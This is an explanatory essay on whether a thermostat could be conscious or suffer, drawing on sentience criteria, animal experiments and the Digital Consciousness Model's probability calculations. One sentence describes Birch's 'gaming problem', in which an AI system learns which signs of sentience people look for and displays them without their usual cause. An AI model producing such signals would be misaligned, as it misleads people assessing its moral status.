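It is tempting to treat the error signal itself as the bad feeling, with a larger error feeling worse. The arithmetic makes this difficult. An engineer can define the error as the set point minus the temperature or as the temperature minus the set point, as long as the rest of the controller follows suit:

| Temperature | Set point minus temperature | Temperature minus set point | Heater |
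|---|---|---|---|
| 18.0 °C | +2.0 | −2.0 | On |
| 19.5 °C | +0.5 | −0.5 | On |
| 20.5 °C | −0.5 | +0.5 | Off |
| 22.0 °C | −2.0 | +2.0 | Off |

With the first definition, the heater comes on when the error rises to +0.5 and goes off when it falls to −0.5. With the second, it comes on at −0.5 and goes off at +0.5. Both controllers heat the room at the same moments. If a negative number meant a bad feeling, the first controller would dislike warmth and the second would dislike cold. The choice of sign can also be physical. One controller might carry the error as +2 volts and another as −2 volts, with the wires to the heater's relay reversed to match. No part of the bimetallic thermostat carries a sign.

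Using only the size of the error avoids this problem but creates another. A system that learns from rewards behaves the same if its designer adds a constant to all of them, provided that it runs indefinitely. Suppose it receives −2 in a cold room and 0 in a comfortable one, and each later reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. Adding 10 to every reward raises the total for every possible plan by 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, so the best plan is still the best. The system behaves as it did before, even though its rewards are now 8 and 10, both positive. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour whether to think of it as avoiding pain or seeking pleasure.

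The constant does matter if the system can stop. A system that earned −2 at every step would end the task if it could do so for a reward of 0, while one that earned +8 would carry on. Perhaps things become bad for a system at the point where it prefers to stop. A wall thermostat has no way to stop, so this test can't identify a zero point for it.

The most natural reason to call "too cold" bad for the thermostat is that the thermostat acts to end the cold, whatever sign an engineer gives the error, but it does so only because somebody connected it to a heater. If the same box were connected to a cooler, its contacts would close in a cold room, the cooler would run, and the contacts would stay closed as the room got colder. From the intentional stance, the device would now want the room as cold as possible. Yet the strip, magnet and contacts would be in the same state as before, so if that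 state was unpleasant with the heater, it should be unpleasant with the cooler too. The badness, if there is any, must therefore be in the whole loop, which consists mostly of the air in the room.

Even the thermostat's whole control loop doesn't show whether it heats the room to escape the cold or to enjoy the warmth, because both descriptions fit the same clicks. A person may likewise eat because hunger is unpleasant, because food is delicious, or both. In people and many animals, other evidence separates the two, because an unpleasant state takes over attention, spoils other pleasures and teaches them to avoid whatever caused it. There is no such evidence for a thermostat, because the cold has no effect inside it other than switching on the heat.

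### Detecting damage

Pain has a clearer direction than an error signal, since it usually accompanies injury. But detecting an injury, which physiologists call nociception, differs from feeling pain, and the International Association for the Study of Pain warns against inferring pain from the activity of sensory neurons alone. As an army doctor in the Second World War, Henry Beecher questioned 215 seriously wounded men and found that about three-quarters had so little pain that they didn't want relief. Many people who have lost a leg, on the other hand, feel pain in the missing foot. After the spinal cord is severed, reflexes below the injury can still respond to harmful stimuli that the person doesn't feel.

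A smoke alarm detects damage, and so does the thermal fuse in a hairdryer, which melts before the motor can burn. A wall thermostat doesn't detect damage, but suffering need not involve pain. In his proposals for animals, Birch allows that more animals may be able to feel good or bad than can feel pain, and he also counts sophisticated learning, attention, working memory or planning as evidence.

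### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

In 2021 Birch and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs, for the UK government. They looked for eight things. A thermostat scores as follows:

| Criterion | Wall thermostat |
|---|---|
| Receptors for harmful stimuli | No. The strip responds to ordinary temperatures, which don't harm it |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | No. It has one sensor and no brain |
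| Connections from those receptors to those regions | No. It has neither |
| Responses to harm that painkillers or anaesthetics change | No |
| Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward | No. It has nothing to weigh against the temperature |
| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | No |
| Associative learning, beyond merely getting used to a stimulus or more sensitive to it | No. Its one bit records a threshold, not a link between events |
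| Signs that the animal values a painkiller when injured | No |

The reviewers counted a criterion only when they had high confidence in the evidence for it. They considered the case for sentience very strong if an animal met seven or more criteria, and strong if it met five or more. Octopuses met seven and true crabs met five. The government then extended its animal welfare bill to both groups.

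The reviewers stressed that a low score can simply mean that nobody has done the experiments, as with many kinds of shrimp. Missing evidence can't explain the thermostat's score of zero, because engineers know everything a thermostat does. But four of the eight criteria concern nerves, brains and drugs, so any machine would fail them. A critic who thinks machines could feel will give those four failures little weight.

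The behavioural criteria are fairer to machines, but also easier to satisfy by design. Birch calls a related difficulty the gaming problem. An AI system, or its designer, may learn which signs people look for and produce them without whatever normally causes them. A few lines of code would give a controller associative learning, for instance by having it link the sound of a front door with the draught that follows. But the controller would lack the many other features that accompany associative learning in a crab and that crabs share with us.

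Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if the evidence is rich enough to show what might harm the system and which precautions would help. In his view, insects qualify and nematode worms don't yet, though he makes the worms a priority for research. A thermostat fails the second condition even if we grant the first. Nobody knows whether warming the room, cooling it or leaving it alone would be better for the thermostat, and the reversible sign of its error signal is a reason to think that no study of the device would settle this.

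### A bee at a hot feeder

Some of the most interesting experiments test the fifth criterion in the table, the trade-off. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bumblebees choose between feeders of different colours. They heated one kind, which held a 40% sugar solution, to 55 °C, a temperature bees normally avoid. The other kind was unheated and held 10, 20, 30 or 40% sugar, depending on the test.

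When the heated and unheated feeders both held 40% sugar solution, the bees mostly avoided the heated ones. They drank more from the heated feeders as the solution in the unheated ones got weaker. The bees used colours they had learned to decide where to go, so their choice depended on memory in the brain and can't be explained just by a sweet taste dulling the heat sensors in their feet.

The wall thermostat can't make this kind of trade-off, because it responds to only one variable and can't weigh a reward against the cold. But a thermostat that also uses electricity prices can. Suppose a household would pay 10 pence an hour to avoid each degree below 20 °C. At 19.2 °C, avoiding the discomfort is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 pence an hour, so the thermostat heats the room when an hour's heating costs 6 pence and waits when it costs 12. It compares discomfort and money on one scale, much as the bees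 seem to do with heat and sugar.

Hardly anyone would conclude that the cold hurts this device, so a trade-off alone can't be enough to show pain. The human body also makes trade-offs that people don't feel. During hard exercise in hot weather, for example, it divides blood between the skin, which needs it for cooling, and the working muscles. The bee result is still some evidence of pain. In people, pain is one of the things that allow an injury to be weighed against hunger or fear, and something similar could be happening in bees' brains, whereas the thermostat follows a weighing rule that somebody wrote and we can read. Gibbons and colleagues treat their findings as consistent with pain and don't claim to have proved it.

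### Could there be a trace of suffering?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering in animals and computers, thinks it is a mistake to look for a point where suffering begins. He doesn't believe that consciousness is something beyond what a system does, which the system either has or lacks. On his view, "suffering" loosely names a collection of processes, such as noticing that things are going against one's goals, acting to change them, learning to avoid them in future and alerting the rest of the mind. A human in agony has all of these processes. A reinforcement-learning program or an enemy in a video game has a few of them in simple form, and Tomasik is prepared to give such systems a very small but non-zero moral weight. By the same reasoning, a thermostat has one or two of them in simple form, because it detects a gap between the room's temperature and its target and acts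 to close it.

This argument is stronger than it first appears because it requires only functionalism, which many scientists accept, and not the double-aspect principle or panpsychism. Someone who thinks suffering consists entirely of such processes can't dismiss the thermostat for lacking something beyond them, and must explain why the processes it does have don't amount to even slight suffering.

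One reply is that having some of a thing's ingredients doesn't always mean having the thing to a small degree. Flour is an ingredient of cake, but a bag of flour isn't even slightly a cake. A concept with blurred edges can still clearly exclude some things, as Schwitzgebel's treatment of borderline consciousness allows. Tomasik can answer that we choose where to stop using the word, and that no fact about nature requires us to stop before the thermostat. That is true on his view, but it also follows that no such fact requires us to include the thermostat.

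The sign problem is harder for him to deal with. If a cold room gives the thermostat a trace of suffering because the device acts to warm it, a warming room might give it a trace of satisfaction because that action is working. He would need to know how the two compare to conclude that the thermostat suffers overall, and the device has no zero point from which to measure them.

The small number is also ambiguous. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the thermostat suffers as a mouse does gives the same expected amount of suffering as certainty that it suffers a thousandth as much. The first is a claim about an unknown fact, and evidence could in principle push it towards 0 or 1. Tomasik's view is closer to the second. He regards the weight as partly a decision about what to care about, so two people could agree on every fact about the thermostat and still choose different weights. Such a weight isn't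 a probability and doesn't belong in the formula for P(suffers). The difference matters when someone multiplies a tiny number by the billions of control loops in the world.

### Preferences without experience

One can also take the thermostat seriously without assuming that it feels anything. Some philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel the benefit. If they are right, a being with wants but no feelings might still have a welfare. Shelly Kagan, for example, argues in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that a sophisticated robot with plans and goals could matter morally even if it felt nothing.

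The blogger jackmastermind leans towards preference welfarism, the view just described, and towards illusionism, the view that consciousness as people usually conceive of it is an illusion. So he asks whether it is wrong to leave the windows open in winter, against his thermostat's preference. He suspects that the "preference" may be too simple to count as one, but he wants a reason why simplicity should matter. He compares people who dismiss simple preferences without giving a reason to a man called Helmut, who has only met people with blue eyes and so ignores the welfare of anyone with brown eyes.

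Many people would say that the missing property is feeling, and that they know from their own experience why it matters. jackmastermind recognizes that an illusionist can't easily say this, and he ends without an answer. Kagan's robot suggests a partial answer, because it has a picture of its future, projects that it could give up or revise, and some grasp of what would count as failure. Given those features, the word "preference" can describe more than a tendency to switch on a heater. They also explain why someone who respects the robot's wishes need not worry about the thermostat's.

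A more practical objection is that the thermostat's preference is too easy to satisfy. On a freezing day with the windows open, the householder can satisfy it by turning the dial down to 5 °C. If a drug could make a poor man content with hunger, most people would think that giving it to him wronged him, because he had interests that the drug didn't serve. The thermostat has no interests apart from the setting, so turning the dial can't wrong it, and it is hard to see how leaving the windows open could.

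Someone may still disagree and close the windows for the thermostat's sake. On a pure preference view, they could do this even if they were certain that it feels nothing.

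## Combining disagreeing theories into one probability

If Seth is right that only living things have experiences, a thermostat has none. If integrated information theory is right, the answer depends on the wiring, and the loop that includes the heater and the room might have experiences. Few people are certain which theory is true, so most have to combine conflicting answers to estimate how likely a thermostat is to have any experience.

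### Counting indicators

The simplest way to combine theories that disagree is a checklist. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness for AI systems. Four come from global workspace theory, four from higher-order theories, two from recurrent processing theory, and one each from attention schema theory and predictive processing. The other two concern agency and embodiment. A system with more indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but the list has no formula for converting the number of indicators into a probability.

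A wall thermostat would get at most one point. It is most likely to get it for recurrence, because the switch's next state depends partly on its present one. It fails the agency indicator, which requires learning from feedback, and the embodiment indicator, which requires a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs. The four-room controller would do better, mainly on the workspace indicators.

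People can also disagree about how much of a property is enough to answer "yes" to a yes-or-no item. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, a blog post about an assessment of this kind, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. There was a little recurrence in its search through possible moves, but the post suggests that such simple feedback might not qualify, and a thermostat's single bit is even simpler.

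A second article by Butlin and colleagues (2025), including Birch and Chalmers, treats indicators as evidence that should inform one's credence that a system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assessments in both papers are conditional on philosophical assumptions such as computational functionalism. To get an overall probability, one also has to estimate how likely these assumptions are to be true, and how likely the thermostat is to feel anything if they are false.

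### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

The Digital Consciousness Model is an attempt to produce that overall number. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, describe its first version, which they built mainly at the research organization Rethink Priorities. It has three main layers:

- 206 indicators, which are the properties closest to what one can observe, such as whether a system is made of carbon compounds or can repair itself.
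- 20 features, such as intelligence, embodiment and recurrence, for which the indicators are evidence. Another 70 narrower "subfeatures" sit between the two layers.
- 13 stances on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory. Others are looser outlooks, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator. A computer then uses those probabilities to randomly mark each indicator as present or absent, works out the consequences, and repeats this hundreds of times. Each stance yields its own probability that the system is conscious, and the final figure is a weighted average of these 13 probabilities.

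Two judgements determine how much a feature counts under a given stance. "Demandingness" measures how rare the feature is among systems that aren't conscious, and "support" measures how much more common it is among systems that are. Shiller and colleagues rate both in words from "weak" to "overwhelming", and give each word a number.

On the stance they call embodied agency, for example, having a body is strongly demanding and gives strong support. "Strongly demanding" means that the odds are 8 to 1 against a non-conscious system having a body, so one in nine has one. "Strong support" multiplies those odds by 8, and the model triples this for features that are strongly demanding, which makes 24. The odds that a conscious system has a body are therefore 24 to 8, or 3 to 1. This gives two likelihood ratios:

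| | If conscious | If not conscious | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a body | 75% | 11% | 6.75 |
| Has no body | 25% | 89% | 0.28 |

The next step uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. Every system starts with a prior probability of 1/6, or odds of 0.2 (1 to 5). Learning only that a system has a body would raise its odds on this stance to 0.2 × 6.75 = 1.35, a probability of 57%. Learning only that it has no body would lower them to 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056, a probability of about 5%.

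### ELIZA's score

The simplest system that Shiller and colleagues assessed is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in what the user typed and used fixed scripts to turn them into plausible questions. Some people nevertheless attributed feelings to it.

ELIZA's overall posterior probability of being conscious is 0.006, or 1 in 167. Every stance counts strongly against it. The highest posterior on any stance is 0.03, from a version of recurrent processing theory that requires feedback but not perception. By comparison, the overall posterior is 0.08 for language models from 2024, 0.49 for chickens and 0.85 for humans.

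Shiller and colleagues don't endorse these figures as the real chances, mainly because the figures depend so much on the prior. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it spreads the results out enough to compare. They have more confidence in the ranking of the four systems and in the direction and strength of the evidence, which a likelihood ratio measures.

ELIZA's likelihood ratio is its posterior odds divided by its prior odds. The posterior odds are 0.006 / 0.994 = 0.00604 and the prior odds are 0.2, so the ratio is 0.030. Shiller and colleagues print 0.05. They may have first rounded the posterior to 0.01, which gives odds of 0.0101 and a ratio of 0.0101 / 0.2 = 0.05. If so, the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA is somewhat stronger than their table suggests.

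With the ratio in hand, readers can put in a prior of their own:

| Prior | Posterior with a ratio of 0.03 | Posterior with a ratio of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 therefore ends at about 1 in 33,000, or 1 in 20,000 with the printed ratio. The prior affects the result much more than the rounding does.

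It is easy to count the same facts twice here. A prior of 1 in 1,000 might be reasonable for a physical object one knows nothing about. But many people would choose a low prior for a chatbot or a thermostat *because* it is simple and can't learn. The likelihood ratio already includes those facts, so applying it to such a prior would make the resulting probability too low.

The ratio also depends somewhat on the prior. For humans, going from a prior of 1/6 to a posterior of 0.85 implies a ratio of 28. Shiller and colleagues also report that a prior of 1/2 gives humans a posterior of 0.95, which implies a ratio of 19 from the same evidence. The ratio changes because the model updates each stance separately and then averages the results, and its developers acknowledge that the averaging isn't Bayesian. For ELIZA the effect is tiny, since all of its posteriors are close to zero.

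### Putting a thermostat in ELIZA's place

Shiller and colleagues haven't published a result for a thermostat. The reasoning below is based on the definitions and numbers in their appendices, not on a run of the model.

Taken literally, a few of the 206 indicators fit a wall thermostat surprisingly well:

| Indicator | Wall thermostat |
|---|---|
| A stimulus below some threshold triggers no response | Yes. Nothing happens until the room cools to 19.5 °C |
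| Activity continues after the trigger weakens | Yes. The heater stays on as the room warms past 19.5 °C |
| The same stimulus can produce different responses | Yes. At 20.0 °C the heater may be on or off |
| The system receives a near-continuous stream of information | Yes. The strip always responds to the air |
| The system's actions change what it senses in predictable ways | Only if the heater and room are connected |
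| Learning that a rewarded response no longer pays | No |
| Detectors for damage to the system | No |
| Repairing itself | No |
| Distinguishing itself from other things | No |

Hysteresis alone accounts for the second and third rows. But most of the list concerns learning, planning, memory for events, social life, language and self-knowledge, and a thermostat has none of these.

ELIZA has no sensors and moves nothing, so a thermostat is most likely to score higher than ELIZA on stances that emphasize contact with the physical world. The most promising is embodied agency, under which "even simple systems" can be conscious if they use perceptual feedback to control a body in pursuit of a goal. Its three relevant features are being embodied, being an organism and pursuing goals. Each has the likelihood ratios worked out above, 6.75 if present and 0.28 if absent.

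A thermostat isn't an organism. Whether it pursues a goal depends on the dispute between McCarthy and Searle. Whether it has a body is also debatable. It has moving contacts and a clear boundary, but the definition of embodiment includes telling oneself apart from other things through physical interaction, which a thermostat can't do. The results depend heavily on what one grants:

| Features granted to the thermostat | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior on this stance | Average over all stances |
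|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28³ = 0.02 | 0.004 | about 0.006 |
| Pursuing goals | 6.75 × 0.28² = 0.53 | 0.10 | about 0.014 |
| Pursuing goals and being embodied | 6.75² × 0.28 = 12.8 | 0.72 | about 0.07 |

In the last column, embodied agency has the same weight as in the model, 8.7%, and a thermostat is assumed to score as low as ELIZA on everything else.

This shortcut probably exaggerates the high scores because it treats the features as known. The real model estimates them from indicators, which leaves some doubt. Chickens plainly have all three features, and the shortcut would give them 0.98 on this stance, but their published score is 0.82. A thermostat has far fewer of the relevant indicators than a chicken, so its score of 0.72 is hard to believe.

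The other promising stance is simple valence, on which representing things as good or bad is evidence of consciousness. The feature that matters most on this stance, "evaluative cognition", requires judgements that go beyond classification, so a thermostat would have to do more than classify the room as too cold. The ability to learn matters nearly as much. The same shortcut gives a thermostat about 0.01 if it represents the temperature and has a body but lacks the other features. Granting it agency too would raise this to 0.09. Because the stance has a weight of 7.7%, even 0.09 would add less than 0.01 to the average.

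A generous scorer could also credit the thermostat with recurrence. On the stance where ELIZA did best, recurrence multiplies the odds by 45 if it is definitely present. But humans score only 0.60 on that stance, which has a weight of 5.8%. Even if a thermostat matched the human score, the stance would add only 0.035 to its average.

A thermostat's total would therefore probably be close to ELIZA's, perhaps 0.01 or 0.02, starting from a prior of 1/6. Even fairly generous scores on one or two stances would leave it below the prior. The total stays low because physical contact with the world can help a system on only a few stances, while a lack of intelligence, learning and complexity counts against it on nearly all of them.

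Oddly, the row of the table most favourable to the thermostat makes the direction of the evidence depend on the prior. With a prior of 1/6, the average falls to 0.07, so the evidence seems to count against the thermostat. But with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the average rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, so the same evidence seems to count very slightly in favour. When the prior is low, one stance with a large likelihood ratio can outweigh a dozen that count against the thermostat.

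### Two ways to average

That effect comes from choosing to average probabilities. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a strict view of what consciousness requires, on which a thermostat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of experience. They give 8% to a middling view that puts the chance at 1 in 100, and 2% to a permissive view that puts it at 1 in 2. These numbers are only illustrative.

| View | Weight | Probability | Weight × probability | Log-odds | Weight × log-odds |
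|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | −9.21 | −8.29 |
| Middling | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | −4.60 | −0.37 |
| Permissive | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.01089 | | −8.66 |

The ordinary weighted average is about 1.1%, or 1 in 92. More than nine-tenths of it (0.01 of 0.01089) comes from the permissive view, which the person thinks is 98% likely to be false.

The right-hand columns show another method, which averages the log-odds of the probabilities and converts the result back into a probability. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Here the average is −8.66, which corresponds to 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,750. The two methods use the same opinions, but their results differ by a factor of more than 60.

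The two methods also respond to different changes. If the strict view's probability were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the ordinary average would still be about 1.1%, but the log-odds method would give about 1 in 360,000. If the permissive view's weight fell from 2% to 1% and the strict view's weight rose by the same amount, the ordinary average would nearly halve, while the log-odds result would fall by less than a tenth.

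The ordinary average follows from the rules of probability if exactly one of the views is true, each weight is the probability that its view is true, and each number being averaged is the chance of experience *given* that view. The calculation is then the same as the earlier one for panpsychism, with more views.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense when the numbers are the overall opinions of several people who have each allowed for the chance of being wrong. It treats a move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 as a large change of opinion, whereas the ordinary average barely changes. If everyone learns something that divides their odds by ten, the combined odds also fall by a factor of ten. This isn't true of the ordinary average, which is why the ratio for humans depended on the prior.

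For theories of consciousness, the ordinary average is the right choice. Someone who gives a theory a 2% chance of being true, and thinks a thermostat would have a 50% chance of being conscious if the theory were true, must give the thermostat at least a 1% chance overall. If that seems too high, they should reconsider one of the two numbers, not the rule for combining them. The log-odds method also fails when a view assigns exactly zero, as Seth's does to anything that isn't alive, because giving that view even a tenth of a percent of the weight would force the combined probability to zero.

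### Where the weights come from

The weights matter a great deal under the ordinary average. Those in the Digital Consciousness Model come from a small survey in which thirteen experts on consciousness rated the plausibility of the stances from 0 to 10. Shiller and colleagues averaged the ratings and scaled them to add up to 1.

The experts disagreed strongly. Their ratings ran from 0 to 9 for biological analogy, the stance that resemblance to living organisms is the best evidence of consciousness, and from 0 to 10 for computational analogy, the stance that the best evidence is human-like information processing. Averaging the ratings evened out most of these differences, so the final weights range only from about 3% to 11%. Giving every stance equal weight instead hardly changes the results.

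The least popular stance, which ties consciousness to electromagnetic fields, has an average rating of 1.69 out of 10. Someone who rates a theory that low might think it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, but scaling the ratings gives it a 3% credence. This minimum may not matter much for ordinary candidates such as chickens, but for a thermostat it could matter more than anything else in the model. If a stance with a 3% credence gave thermostats an even chance of being conscious, it would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall probability by itself.

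None of the 13 is that permissive, partly because Shiller and colleagues describe them in general terms. They represent integrated information theory by features such as the integration of information from several sources, coherence and selective attention, rather than by calculating Φ. The two-element photodiode that the theory itself counts as conscious would score poorly on these features. The model therefore reflects what the theory suggests about people and animals more than its implications for very small devices.

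They also left out panpsychism, which they list among the views they might add. In the earlier example, 10% credence in panpsychism added 0.0051 to a thermostat's probability. Adding that to a result of 0.006 would nearly double it. But if the 13 stances gave the thermostat only 0.00003, as they give ELIZA from a prior of 1 in 1,000, panpsychism would account for more than 99% of the total. The choice of which views to include can thus matter more than all 206 indicators. Panpsychism would also be hard to fit into the model, because if experience is everywhere, a device's inability to learn is no evidence that it lacks experience.

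Shiller and colleagues recognize that their average is valid only if their list of stances is complete, and that the list is incomplete. They considered adding a placeholder for theories nobody has thought of, but didn't know what weight to give it or what it would predict.

### How reliable is the evidence?

The figure for ELIZA is based on a single set of answers, which Shiller and colleagues supplied themselves because they thought the answers uncontroversial. That seems fair for a program whose workings are known, and it would be fair for a thermostat too. But some indicators are open to interpretation. Whether a thermostat "prefers" 20 °C, for instance, depends on what a preference is, and someone who already thinks machines can't be conscious may set a higher standard for having one.

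A more serious problem is that the model treats related pieces of evidence as independent. Shiller and colleagues borrow Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. The indicators include several kinds of learning, such as connecting two events separated by a gap, building chains of associations, and linking sights with sounds. A thermostat lacks all of these for the same reason, which is that it can't learn.

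Suppose each of four such failures would halve the odds on its own. Treating them as independent divides the odds by 16, but if all four reflect the same fact, together they should only halve the odds. Grouping the indicators under shared subfeatures reduces this error but does not remove it, so the likelihood ratio for a system that lacks almost every indicator is probably too extreme.

The result also depends on the numbers assigned to verbal grades of evidence. Shiller and colleagues reran 11 of the stances with fewer grades, merging "overwhelming" with "strong" and "moderate" with "weak". The results moved in the same direction as before, but much less for ELIZA and humans. On global workspace theory, the human score fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. Nobody has measured how often non-conscious systems have a body or a model of themselves, so neither set of numbers is better supported.

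A forthcoming version may improve on some of this. According to Shiller and colleagues, an August 2026 article in *The Economist* used the same model and indicators with updated data and a calibration process from that version.

### A model that includes a thermostat

Chandaria and colleagues developed a related model and applied it to a thermostat. Arvo Muñoz Morán worked on both models, and the newer one uses the older one's grades of support and demandingness.

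The model replaces the 13 stances with five levels of description for a system. The coarsest is behaviour. The second is computation, where most readings of workspace and higher-order theories belong. The third is the physical pattern of causes, which matters in integrated information theory, and the fourth is the self-maintenance of an organism. The fifth and finest adds the organism's interaction with its surroundings. Users divide their credence among the levels according to where they think the basis of consciousness lies.

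This arrangement helps explain why theories agree or disagree. Two systems can behave alike but compute differently, and two that compute alike can have different physical causes inside them. For example, a digital thermostat and a bimetallic one may switch at the same temperatures and differ only at the finer levels. The levels are also linked, so evidence about computation still shifts the probability, though less, for someone who thinks self-maintenance is what matters.

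Chandaria and colleagues treat the view that consciousness requires living tissue differently, as a condition that can rule out a system however well it does in other respects. Under this condition, an indicator counts only if the right kind of material produces it.

Chandaria and colleagues also distinguish between a system that lacks an indicator and one to which the indicator doesn't apply. Several indicators in the older model's list concern activation steering, a technique for changing what a neural network produces by altering the numbers inside it. A bimetallic thermostat has no such numbers, so they would give these indicators a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. Learning does apply, because we can test whether a thermostat learns, and it doesn't. Counting the inapplicable indicators as failures too would overstate the evidence against the thermostat.

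Their results for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and divides credence among the levels. They present this spread as a measure of how much the assumptions matter, not as an established range for the real probability.

Chandaria and colleagues use a thermostat and a human to check their model's "face validity", meaning whether it gives the answers people already expect in cases that seem obvious. They report that the model passes. Shiller and colleagues similarly say that sensible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA give them more confidence in their model's results for language models.

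Checking that a model gives the thermostat a low probability of feeling anything is reasonable when the aim is to assess harder cases. But a model that gave it a high probability would have failed the check, and its developers would have had a reason to change it. The low probability is therefore partly a condition for accepting the model, so it can't also count as independent evidence that thermostats feel nothing.

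## How low the probability can reasonably go

Nearly everyone agrees that a thermostat is very unlikely to feel anything, but "very unlikely" could mean 1 in 100, 1 in a million or exactly zero. The difference hardly matters for a single thermostat, but it matters a great deal if someone multiplies the probability by the number of thermostats in the world or uses a probability cutoff to decide what deserves moral concern.

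### What people say about simple systems

In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 of them completed it. About 1,090 answered a question about which groups have at least some conscious members:

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
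| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% | 27.1% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% | 13.1% |
| AI systems of the time | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14.2% |
| Particles | 2.0% | 89.1% | 8.9% |

On another question, 7.5% accepted or leaned towards panpsychism. This looks inconsistent with the 2% for particles, as *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) points out. Some of the panpsychists may hold a view like Chalmers's fallback position, on which particles have only the ingredients of experience.

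These figures show how many philosophers hold each view, but not how confident they are. The 89% who reject conscious particles could include some who think the chance is 1 in 10 and others who think it is 1 in a billion.

In 2007 the psychologist Heather Gray and colleagues published a survey of 2,399 people. Respondents saw two characters at a time and judged which was more capable of something, such as feeling pain or planning, according to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*. The survey covered 18 of these capacities and, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, which Gray's team called experience and agency. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* reports that the robot scored moderate on agency and low on experience. Because people were comparing characters,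 the low experience score means that they thought the robot felt less than the others did. It doesn't show how many thought the robot felt nothing.

In a 2017 report, Muehlhauser puts the probability of consciousness at 85% for chimpanzees, 70% for chickens, 60% for rainbow trout, 10% for fruit flies and 7% for a species of crab. The only machine on his list is the Go program AlphaGo, at less than 5%.

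None of these surveys asked about thermostats, and Muehlhauser gives no figure for them. He finds it hard to justify going below 5% for any creature with at least a hundred times as many neurons as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302. A thermostat has no neurons, so this minimum doesn't apply to it. His reasoning about AlphaGo is more relevant. He could largely trace what the program did and saw nothing in it that looked like consciousness, but he still felt he had to allow a non-negligible probability because many scholars hold views that seem to imply AlphaGo is conscious. The same reasoning applies to a thermostat, although fewer scholars hold views that would include one.

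### Reasons not to go to zero

A credence of exactly zero can never change, because multiplying prior odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Someone who starts there would have to stay at zero even after learning that the best-supported theory of consciousness in 2200 counts thermostats as conscious. Someone who starts at 1 in a million could reach an even chance, but only if the evidence were very strong, with a likelihood ratio of about a million.

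Another reason for caution is that, according to Hoel (2026) in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, there are hundreds of theories of consciousness and no agreed way to tell by experiment which is right. In *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, Schwitzgebel argues that we have little ground for confident claims about how widespread experience is in the universe. He also says, in *AI and Consciousness*, that conscious AI in the near future might be impossible but isn't *obviously* impossible. One can say the same of a conscious thermostat, since at least one serious theory allows it, though a person may still be right to reject the idea.

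The true theory may also be one that nobody has thought of yet. Write *u* for the probability of that, and *q* for the chance that such a theory would count a thermostat as conscious. Then:

P(experience) = (1 − *u*) × P(experience, given a known theory) + *u* × *q*

Suppose *u* is 0.5 and the known theories together give the thermostat 1 in 100,000. The total then depends mostly on *q*:

| *q* | P(experience) |
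|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 180,000 |

One way to estimate *q* is to treat the existing theories as a sample. If 3 theories in 300 would count a thermostat as conscious, that suggests a *q* of 1 in 100. But the sample may be biased. Theorists who share the usual verdict on simple devices tend to reject or repair any theory that conflicts with it, so the existing theories may be stricter than the evidence about people requires. On the other hand, Muehlhauser observes that early progress in sciences other than physics tends to produce more complicated models of whatever they study. If consciousness follows that pattern, a future theory will probably have stricter requirements than present ones, and *q* should be lower. This second point seems stronger, because even simple mental abilities have turned out to need a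 lot of machinery. But a *q* as low as 1 in a million seems hard to justify for a theory no one can describe yet.

People have also been too quick to deny that others have minds. Kate Bainbridge's carers assumed she was unconscious while she was frightened and in pain. Into the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on newborns with a paralysing drug and little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed newborns barely felt pain. Muehlhauser notes that researchers keep finding sophisticated behaviour in animals they once thought incapable of it. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, quoted by The Debrief, says that researchers who search with an open mind tend to find at least some indicators of awareness in a wide range of living and artificial systems.

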